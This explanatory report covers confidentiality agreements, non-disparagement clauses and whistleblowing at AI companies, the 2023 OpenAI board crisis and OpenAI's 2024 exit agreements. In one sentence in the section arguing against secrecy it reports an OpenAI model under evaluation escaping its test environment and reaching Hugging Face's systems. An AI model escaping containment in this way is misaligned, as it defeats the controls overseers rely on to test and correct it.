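# Confidentiality and dissent inside AI companies under crisis and competition

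## What AI companies restrict, by what means and for what reasons

Companies that develop advanced AI limit what their staff may say about their work to outsiders and sometimes to one another. They enforce these limits through contracts, access controls, approval procedures, investigations and dismissals, and usually justify them by citing competition, the threat of theft or an emergency. The practice became a public dispute in 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against broad confidentiality agreements (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026).

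xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put one such agreement on the public record by quoting it in a lawsuit against a former engineer. Every xAI employee has to sign it. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), confidential information includes trade secrets, source code and "any other non-public information that a competitor of Company could use" to xAI's disadvantage. The duty continues after the job ends, with exceptions only for what the job requires or an officer expressly permits.

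Suppose an xAI researcher thinks the company skipped a safety test before releasing a model. That information is non-public, and a rival's sales team could use it. Read literally, the clause forbids her from ever telling anyone outside the company, and she has to start from that wording when deciding whether to speak. A court might read it more narrowly, however, and because the complaint quotes only extracts, the contract may contain exceptions elsewhere, such as for reports to government.

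### The instruments

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids a worker to disclose specified facts, documents and code. It does not cover opinions, so someone who has signed one can still call her employer reckless, as long as she uses no internal information to support the charge. The law also limits what an NDA can forbid. In Britain, a contract term is void to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure, meaning one for which the law forbids retaliation.

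American law gives companies a reason to draft these agreements broadly. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A company that lets its staff talk freely about internal results may therefore be unable to defend them as trade secrets. When xAI sued OpenAI over alleged poaching of staff and secrets, it attached its employee agreements as proof of such measures, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's commentary *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. The secrets it listed included product roadmaps and performance metrics. But in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time, ruling that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats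 X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals no secret and that a confidentiality agreement would therefore allow. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in October 2026, wrote that the clause he had signed "forbids any criticism forever". Such terms have been fairly common. McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, has acknowledged that his company once included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

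Companies offer departing employees exit agreements, often in return for money or equity. These agreements can forbid the signer to disclose company information, criticise the company or reveal the agreement's own terms. An OpenAI version, excerpted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), required the signer to keep its terms confidential "now and forever". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign and so put his vested equity (shares he had already earned) at risk. According to the whistleblower-support group AIWI, he had also signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined, so he was free to criticise the company but not to disclose its information.

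Compartmentalisation limits workers to the information they need for their own tasks. It does not forbid speech, but a researcher without access to launch records never learns that her company skipped a test, and laws against retaliation cannot help her because nobody has retaliated. OpenAI long practised little compartmentalisation. A Reuters report carried by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* says that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

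Under publication review, staff need approval before they publish research. The xAI agreement has a minimal version of this rule, under which an employee may not publish confidential information unless the job requires it or an officer authorises it. A reviewer can block a paper or cut its most awkward result. The author can still share that result with colleagues if internal restrictions on sharing information allow it.

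A leak investigation is a company's attempt to find out who disclosed or took internal information. The xAI lawsuit shows how broad one can be. By xAI's account, a routine review of security logs in August 2025 showed that the engineer had copied files to a personal system shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI. A week later he signed an authorisation for experts to copy his accounts and devices. It covered any communications about AI, xAI's competitors or his general field of work, even if they contained nothing confidential. He had lawyers, and xAI says that he admitted the copying in writing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California then issued its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*. This was a serious case of alleged theft, but a search on the same terms for the source of a press story would expose every conversation about the company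 on the suspect's accounts and devices, including those with a lawyer or a regulator unless someone took care to exclude them.

Dismissing an employee who speaks out removes one critic and warns the others. Where the law protects a disclosure, the employer may not dismiss someone for making it, but outsiders will find it hard to establish why someone was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. She denies the discrimination. Her former colleagues have no way to tell which account is true, and the cautious ones will presumably assume that she was dismissed for objecting.

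### One skipped test, four acts

Company rules often do not distinguish between four things that a worried employee might do: dissent internally, criticise in public without revealing secrets, leak, or blow the whistle. The version of the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January is a good example for separating them, partly because outsiders can read it. In a survey for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI and Anthropic answered that they had such policies but did not publish them. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also judges OpenAI's revised policy to be the most comprehensive among frontier companies.

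A researcher at OpenAI might believe that her managers skipped red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave before its release) to meet a launch date.

An OpenAI employee who is worried about a launch can object to her manager, argue the point in a launch meeting or write to the anonymous Integrity Line. OpenAI's policy encourages this internal dissent and lists "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes" as an example of a safety concern. What happens next depends on how OpenAI classifies her report. If someone intentionally broke a company safety policy, the report concerns misconduct. OpenAI then aims to acknowledge it within two business days, investigates, and normally gives her an update within 30 calendar days of the report. If it counts only as an "AI Safety Concern", there is no formal investigation. The compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision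 with sufficient information, and may take the matter to senior leadership or a board committee. It may also conclude that the launch was a business decision made by the appropriate people, and close the file without requiring any test.

She can also write publicly that OpenAI releases models too fast and publishes too little about its testing, citing only public documents. Because this criticism reveals no secrets, confidentiality agreements don't cover it, however much it embarrasses the company, but a non-disparagement clause would.

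A researcher who sends the internal launch checklist to a journalist is leaking, which means disclosing internal information to an outsider without authorisation. The policy classes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, and does not distinguish a worried researcher from one who sells documents to a rival. A disclosure can be a leak even if the recipient is competent and discreet. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with the engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the researcher emailed the checklist to someone at METR on her own initiative, she would still be leaking it, even though OpenAI could give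 the same person the same file for an assessment.

Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The researcher could report the skipped test to the Attorney General of California, and the policy does not require her to tell OpenAI first. Whether a statute also protects her depends on what she reports and where she works.

A disclosure can be both a leak and whistleblowing, because leaking is defined by the lack of authorisation, and whistleblowing by purpose and recipient. According to the policy's appendix for the European Union, the law may protect a disclosure to the press if the company or the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. An email to a newspaper that the main policy treats as misconduct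 could therefore be lawful whistleblowing if an employee in Dublin sent it.

The choice of words can decide how people judge a case. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over information they had allegedly given to an outside safety organisation. A company spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information", while a member of Congress said it looked like the firing of whistleblowers. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports both statements. Nobody outside the company can rule out either description without knowing what the researchers shared and why.

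### The case for secrecy

A leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the developer can recover that money only if rivals cannot get the result for free. Much of what makes a model good is know-how that a competent engineer could explain in an afternoon. Patents protect this knowledge poorly, and secrecy protects it well only until someone discloses it.

Theft is a more serious concern than imitation. A model's weights are the numerical values that determine how it behaves, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it and without any duty to keep its safeguards. The Reuters report lists several cases involving AI companies. A jury convicted a former Google employee in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, and in October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding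 a recording device in an executive conference room. In July, outside security researchers had used a rival's AI model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and had reached the company's main code repository. The repository's complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search it, which strengthens the argument for compartments. When OpenAI (2026) announced its policy, it tied its ban on revealing trade secrets to the technology's implications for US national security.

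Some findings are dangerous no matter who publishes them or why. A researcher who publishes a reliable way around a model's safeguards, or a software flaw that a model has learned to exploit, helps attackers if no one has fixed the problem yet.

Another argument for confidentiality is that it protects candour, and critics of corporate secrecy often underrate it. Staff write "I think this launch is a mistake" more readily when they expect only colleagues to read it. If any message might appear in a newspaper, cautious people stop writing messages, and managers let fewer people see the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep a fairly open research culture inside the company, which helps them recruit and come up with ideas. Keeping information from outsiders makes some of that internal openness possible. Confidentiality also protects people who make complaints. OpenAI, for example,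 shares the names in a report only with the few people who need them.

### The case against

Nearly all of this concerns things that a rival, a thief or an attacker could use. Knowing whether a company ran its safety test doesn't help anyone build a model, but it matters a good deal to people who will live with the model's effects. The objection to a clause like xAI's is that it treats both kinds of information the same way.

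Staff are usually the first to know when something has gone wrong, and outsiders depend on them to an unusual degree. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, the laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. One Google DeepMind employee, quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, said that disclosure by staff is often "the only way that people find out" about harms. Outside assessors reduce this dependence, but they rely on access that the company has agreed to give.

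The danger may also come from an act that is reckless but legal, in which case an exception for reporting crimes is of little use to an employee who wants to report it. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw what happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model under evaluation escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether American law would have protected her if she had warned a government body beforehand, because protections for private-sector workers mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing.

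Broad rules also keep people from saying things the rules don't forbid. Researchers have studied this chilling effect in many workplaces outside AI. Even an unenforceable rule can silence people, because few engineers will hire a lawyer to check whether a contract clause is void. A DeepMind employee doubted that the company could enforce its ban on criticism but expected it to work anyway: "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

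Staff who raise concerns can be wrong. The researcher may not know that another team ran the test last month, and OpenAI has a point when it calls safety concerns "high context". That is a reason to let someone independent check her claim, but it does little to justify keeping the claim from everyone except the people who approved the launch. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on such questions, goes further and wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to resign in public. He argues that companies fear losing talent and that events may move faster than legislation. He seems right that this would give staff leverage, but it would not tell the public whether the objectors were correct.

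Competition justifies less secrecy than companies tend to assume. Some OpenAI employees had complained since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 that the company's security was too lax, and several came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". On the dissenters' account, competition kept the company from protecting its secrets as tightly as they wanted. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and has acted on the risks it found.

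### Four questions to ask of a rule

By these arguments, a restriction can be sound when a company adopts it but not three years later, or sound for model weights but indefensible for a test record. Four questions help determine whether a restriction is sound.

A company may write a confidentiality rule in response to a theft, a press story or a quarrel on the board, or it may adopt a lawyer's standard template that was not written in response to any particular threat.

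A company's stated reason for a restriction may differ from the event that prompted it. For example, a company may tighten access after an embarrassing article but cite foreign espionage as the reason. Readers can assess that explanation by examining whether the rule would stop a spy.

Under the xAI agreement, an officer can permit an individual disclosure, which leaves the decision with the management that the disclosure might embarrass. A court or legislature could decide instead, or a sunset clause could end the restriction on a set date unless someone renews it.

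It is hard to say whether the DeepMind clause has ended. On 30 October 2026 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. Days later Google said it had dropped the post-employment part for new hires, but the researchers who had protested still had the old wording in their contracts.

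## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Much of the secrecy inside AI companies is not required by contract. People also keep quiet because they expect someone more powerful to outmanoeuvre them if they speak, and such secrecy did a lot to shape the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November and decided to reinstate him the following Tuesday. In between, almost all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave.

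A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its board could dismiss the chief executive. Of its six members, Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not, and Sutskever calls them the independent directors.

Most of what outsiders know about the directors' reasons comes from Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. Musk cofounded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. Lawyers in the case questioned the main participants under oath in 2025 and 2026. Sworn testimony is better evidence than anonymous press accounts, but the witnesses were recalling events from about two years earlier, and some had a lot at stake. Sutskever valued his OpenAI shares at about $7 billion when he testified in May 2026, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year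 gathering proof*.

### A case prepared in secret

Some of the dissent began openly. In September 2022 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management and apparently gave it to him. She objected to "constant panic around our projects" and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly (Field, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, 2026). The list doesn't seem to have resolved much. In testimony that the court heard in May 2026, Murati stood by the criticisms and said that Altman had told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

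In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman. After several directors left in quick succession, Sutskever began talking to the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever, who thought Altman should be dismissed, wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

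Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. Asked why he hadn't sent it to Altman, he said Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Sutskever also wrote a memo about Brockman, which may explain why a New Yorker investigation of April 2026 described about 70 pages of memos, a figure repeated in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Some of the screenshots came from personal phones, allegedly to get around monitoring of company devices, according to *Sam Altman*, a French article about the same investigation.

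The directors depended on Altman for much of what they knew. Toner testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Ronan Farrow, who wrote the New Yorker investigation with Andrew Marantz, says that in late 2022 Altman told the board a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. If directors doubt a chief executive's word, asking him about the accusations before acting only gets them another answer they doubt, and it gives him time to find allies.

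In October 2023 Toner put her board seat at risk by publishing an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembers it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and supported the idea at least at one point. A few weeks later he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman. The directors who removed him had come together late and agreed on little else, so "faction" is a slightly misleading word for them.

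Secrecy also kept the case from getting a proper test. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her account with the other executives named in the memo, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. The memo suggested people the directors might interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. Every interview would have raised the chance that Altman heard about the plan. In the deposition, Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

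One of his secondhand claims concerned whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo had to go through an internal safety board. Murati later said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip that board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Her testimony supports the memo on an important point, but she had also supplied the memo's evidence. According to California Insider, Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and blamed the trouble on misunderstandings.

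### From the dismissal to the return

Four directors signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. The next day they announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. They also removed Brockman from the board. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that they had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight, not on a single cause. Such a pattern is hard to explain in a short statement. Sutskever had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

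Three senior researchers resigned on the Friday in solidarity with Altman. Microsoft had invested some $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the directors' wording did not satisfy him and that they could have told him about the incidents behind it. He also worried that employees would "leave en masse", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*.

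At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her answer shocked people, but it makes sense for the board of a charity. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and someone might reasonably think that a company its own directors can't supervise does not serve that mission. The executives thought the mission could not be served without the company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he "definitely" did not think these qualified. He was also unhappy about a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The other directors were more receptive, he said, but the talks ended almost at once because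 of practical obstacles.

Murati was in the most awkward position. She had supplied much of the evidence, and Toner testified that the concerns Murati and Sutskever raised had strengthened the board's own. But Murati testified that she wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". From Sunday evening to Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return. In one, she told him the directors had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues with you".

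Toner blamed Murati for not telling her staff how much her complaints had contributed to the decision. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's position may have been consistent, since someone can think her boss manages badly and still expect his sudden removal to wreck the company. But her silence mattered a great deal to the staff, because they knew Altman and had only one vague sentence from the board, and neither of the executives who could have explained more did so.

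During the night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming company Twitch. Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. On Monday Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. PYMNTS reported that Shear promised to investigate how the dismissal came about. The board decided on Tuesday to rehire Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

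### What the signatures can show

The letter to the board said that its handling of the dismissal had undermined the company and its mission. It also told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. The signers threatened to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. In the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, they used the threat of exit to strengthen their voice. More than 500 people had signed by Monday morning, and 738 by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

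There is good evidence that many of the employees who signed the letter meant it. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* shows that the three researchers who resigned on the Friday did so before there was a letter to sign. Hundreds of employees posted messages of support for Altman under their own names. Their complaint about the process was also fair, and a person could make it without taking a view on Altman's honesty.

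The staff also had money at stake, which alone was reason to sign the letter. Thrive Capital and possibly others had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close at the beginning of December, and no one had yet been paid. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. OpenAI had planned another sale for early 2024. Some investors were considering writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to pressure the board, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

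Signing carried little risk. Gulf News reported that the letter said Microsoft had assured jobs for everyone, and according to Fortune (2023), the head of Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Refusing to sign could be riskier, because colleagues could see whose names were missing and Altman might soon be back in charge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, did not sign. He has said that he agreed the board should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent replacement. He has also said that there was pressure to sign. This is one account from someone who fell out with the company, and it doesn't show how many others felt the same pressure.

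The letter had powerful backers too. Murati was the first to sign it, and in a text to a Microsoft executive she called it "our petition". Altman asked her during the night whether it was time to send it to the board. Shontell wrote that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft it, but she gave no source. This doesn't make the support insincere, but a junior engineer was looking at a document the chief technology officer had already signed, rather than a petition circulated among equals.

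The clearest evidence that people could sign without trusting Altman comes from the two executives whose accusations had brought the crisis about. Sutskever signed within days of voting to dismiss Altman for dishonesty. *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports his testimony that he had feared "the company would be destroyed" otherwise. He denied in his deposition that he had worried about his shares. Murati also signed, and she still stands by her complaints.

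Almost no one else has given comparable testimony. Employees who signed that Monday could have been motivated by conviction, fear for the company, money or pressure from colleagues. An anonymous vote might have helped to separate these motives, as might the number who actually left, but the board gave way before anyone had to carry out the threat. Even the 23 missing names are hard to interpret, because some of those people may have been away. The letter is strong evidence that the staff preferred Altman's return to the collapse of OpenAI. Most of them had never seen the accusations against him, so their signatures are weak evidence about whether he had misled the board.

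### The WilmerHale review

The new board asked Bret Taylor, its chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, to oversee a review. Both had joined the board after the dismissal. OpenAI (2023) announced that December that they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long and a statement of full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

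According to that summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its authority and had accurately described its reasons in its public statement. It also found that the directors had moved too fast, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

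That last finding is hard, though perhaps not impossible, to reconcile with the evidence about safety approvals. The directors might have objected to what Altman told them about a safety review without thinking the product itself dangerous. Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related". Readers cannot settle the question from the summary because it does not specify which statements WilmerHale examined or whether the firm found them false.

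It is uncertain whether a full report exists. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had "submitted their report", but according to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later found that the inquiry had produced no written report. OpenAI's announcement fits the later account better, because it mentions briefings and findings but no written report. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that six people involved in the inquiry said it appeared designed to limit transparency. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been too removed from the process to judge the investigation.

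OpenAI announced several governance changes along with the summary. Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors joined from outside the company. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, created more board committees, including one on its mission, and set up a hotline for employees and contractors to report concerns anonymously.

The hotline might have helped someone like Murati in 2022, who had a complaint about management and could take it only to the manager. It is less clear that it would have helped Sutskever, a director with direct access to the board, who hid his memo because he thought Altman could defeat any process Altman knew about. An anonymous line would address that concern only if the people who receive a report about the chief executive don't answer to him. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would receive such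 a report.

### Which habits lasted

The emergency arrangements lasted only days. OpenAI had three chief executives in less than a week and then reinstated the first, and the plan to move the staff to Microsoft lapsed.

The directors' reasons for dismissing Altman stayed secret long after the dismissal. They could justify hiding their discussions from him until they dismissed him, but that justification was gone by Friday afternoon. After that, they may have kept quiet partly to protect Murati, since a full explanation would have exposed her as a source. The new board faced no such crisis in March 2024 but still published only a summary. Sutskever's account of his memo became public because Musk sued and lawyers could compel witnesses to answer. Musk lost in May 2026, when the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides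 with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict did not decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

The open letter of 2024 on confidentiality agreements drew only thirteen signatures, which suggests that the revolt of November 2023 had not made it much easier to criticise the leadership. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 letter asked for something quite different and nobody's share sale depended on it. The hotline survived in some form as the Integrity Line, but it was for people who still worked at OpenAI. Those who left in early 2024 faced the company's exit agreements instead.

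## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for life. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the practice on 17 May 2024 and published the documents the following week. The practice had stayed hidden partly because, as Piper reported in her first article, former staff broke the agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed.

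### How the documents worked together

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which entitled them to a share of a holding company's profits. Units normally vested over four years, a quarter at the end of the first year and the rest monthly. Someone who left after two years had earned half of their units and probably thought of them as pay.

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If an employee did not sign, the company would cancel all her units, including the vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and an employee who noticed this clause when she joined would have had little reason to expect anything more. But apart from a few rights that the company could not take away, OpenAI could decide the "form and substance" of the release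 when she was leaving.

The departing employee then received a letter. In a version that Vox published, OpenAI (2024) acknowledged her resignation and repeated that she had 60 days to sign a release if she wanted to keep her vested units. But the release became void unless she signed it within seven days. Piper reported that one departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and learned that not signing "could impact your equity".

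The departing employee got only the right to keep her vested units in exchange for signing. She gave up her right to sue OpenAI over almost anything that had happened during her employment, including retaliation. She also promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to anyone about OpenAI, its officers or its investors "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise had no end date and no exception for true criticism. She kept any labour-law rights that a contract cannot remove, and she could still obey a court order.

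The secrecy clause let her discuss the terms with her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If her father then mentioned them to a friend, she was liable for the breach. She couldn't warn a colleague who was about to resign, or explain to a journalist why she had no comment.

If OpenAI proved she had broken the agreement, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. Disputes went to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, so even a successful challenge might not have produced a public ruling. There was a decent argument that the clause was invalid, because a contract normally requires each side to give something new, and OpenAI was offering people equity they already had. OpenAI could have answered that the equity had been conditional on a release from the start.

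OpenAI's units had no open market, so staff sold them mainly through tender offers, in which investors buy from many employees at once. The 2023 agreement let OpenAI decide who could take part. According to Piper, one former employee who rejected the first release and hired a lawyer then received different papers. These no longer threatened to cancel his units, but they barred him from future sales unless he signed. If he refused, he might never be able to sell units that were worth a great deal on paper.

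Another clause let OpenAI remove a unit holder if it decided in good faith that keeping that person would be "materially adverse" to its interests. It could then reduce the person's units to zero at its sole discretion. A company could easily see a prominent critic that way, so even someone who had never signed the release had reason to be careful.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in the spring of 2024. Sources disagree about how much money he put at risk. Patel, a podcaster who later interviewed him, said at least $2 million, while Sayidali and colleagues said nearly $2 million. A figure of $1.7 million also circulates.

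Kokotajlo wrote in a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c that it was unclear how to value the equity, but that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that he was counting the equity as part of that net worth, so by his estimate the family would have had at most 15% of its wealth without it. This share is more informative than the dollar figures, which depend on the price assumed for units that people could rarely sell.

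He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI later, but had no particular revelation in mind. He wrote at the time that he was not sure what he would want to say.

In the interview with Patel, Kokotajlo gave several explanations for why so few people had done the same. Some of his friends signed on their last day without reading all the paperwork. He recalled that the warning about equity was near the top and the promise not to criticise came a couple of pages later. Others may have assumed that such terms were standard. Kokotajlo thinks non-disparagement agreements are fairly common, but that companies more often offer a bonus for signing one than threaten to take away what the person already has.

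The argument he found hardest to resist was that he could sign and criticise OpenAI anyway, because it would never dare to sue. He suspects that many people accepted this argument. The prediction may have been right, but anyone who signed and then spoke still risked losing the same equity and having to pay OpenAI's legal costs.

His circumstances made refusing easier than it would have been for many colleagues. He had earned an OpenAI salary for two years and said losing the equity would make basically no difference to how his family lived. He also expected AI to transform the world by about 2030, which made money for later seem less valuable. He still described himself as very afraid, particularly of accidentally breaking the law.

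Kokotajlo also credits Leopold Aschenbrenner with a similar refusal. As Kokotajlo understands it, Aschenbrenner had been at OpenAI for less than a year and had no vested equity, so the company offered to vest some of his equity if he signed. He declined and got nothing. Both men gave up money for the freedom to speak, but the equity Aschenbrenner turned down had not yet vested. OpenAI had a stronger legal position with him because it was offering him something in return for his promise.

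### What an unenforced threat costs

OpenAI's leaders stressed afterwards that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But the clause could still silence people, as an example with invented odds shows. Suppose a former employee with $1.7 million in vested equity wants to publish a critical essay, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel the equity in response. Her expected loss is 0.05 × $1,700,000, or $85,000. Few people would pay that much to publish an essay, particularly one that mostly benefits strangers. Even at a 1% chance, the expected loss is $17,000.

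For most people the deterrent would be larger than the expected loss, because losing nearly everything is disproportionately bad. Suppose her family has $2 million in total, but would have only $300,000 without the equity. Economists often assume that people care about proportional changes in their wealth, so that halving a fortune hurts as much as halving modest savings. She would then give up about $181,000 to avoid the 5% risk, more than twice the expected loss of $85,000. The threat could work without OpenAI ever canceling a unit, and if OpenAI never had, that could simply mean that nobody had tested the threat.

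The agreements also affected people who had never worked at OpenAI. Outsiders may be mildly reassured when a former safety researcher says nothing critical about the company. They could discount her silence if they knew she had signed a non-disparagement clause, but the secrecy clause kept them from finding out. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that signing a secret clause should disqualify people from roles in which others might read their silence as approval. The same participant, who had signed at least three ordinary confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, defended such agreements because they leave people free to discuss what they learn from other sources.

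*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* is an attempt to identify which former staff were under non-disparagement terms. Several people who said they had never signed were removed from its list. So was Beth Barnes of METR, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, who reported that she had recently been released from her agreement. This doesn't show that the agreement influenced METR's work, but readers of that work would have wanted to know about it.

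### The retreat

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's first article. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He invited any former employee worried about an old agreement to contact him. Jason Kwon, a senior executive, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

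Piper then published documents that made these statements harder to accept. Altman's signatures are on the 2023 agreement, which explicitly provides for cancelling the units of anyone who does not sign a release. He may well have been telling the truth, since the clause comes about fifty pages in and chief executives sign many long documents without reading them closely, but his signatures show that he had the chance to know about it. Kwon's position was more awkward, because his name is on a short letter telling a departing employee that she must sign to keep her vested units.

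On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo, quoted in a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. OpenAI also said that it would stop enforcing non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, and would remove the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. Non-solicitation terms typically restrict recruiting a former employer's staff.

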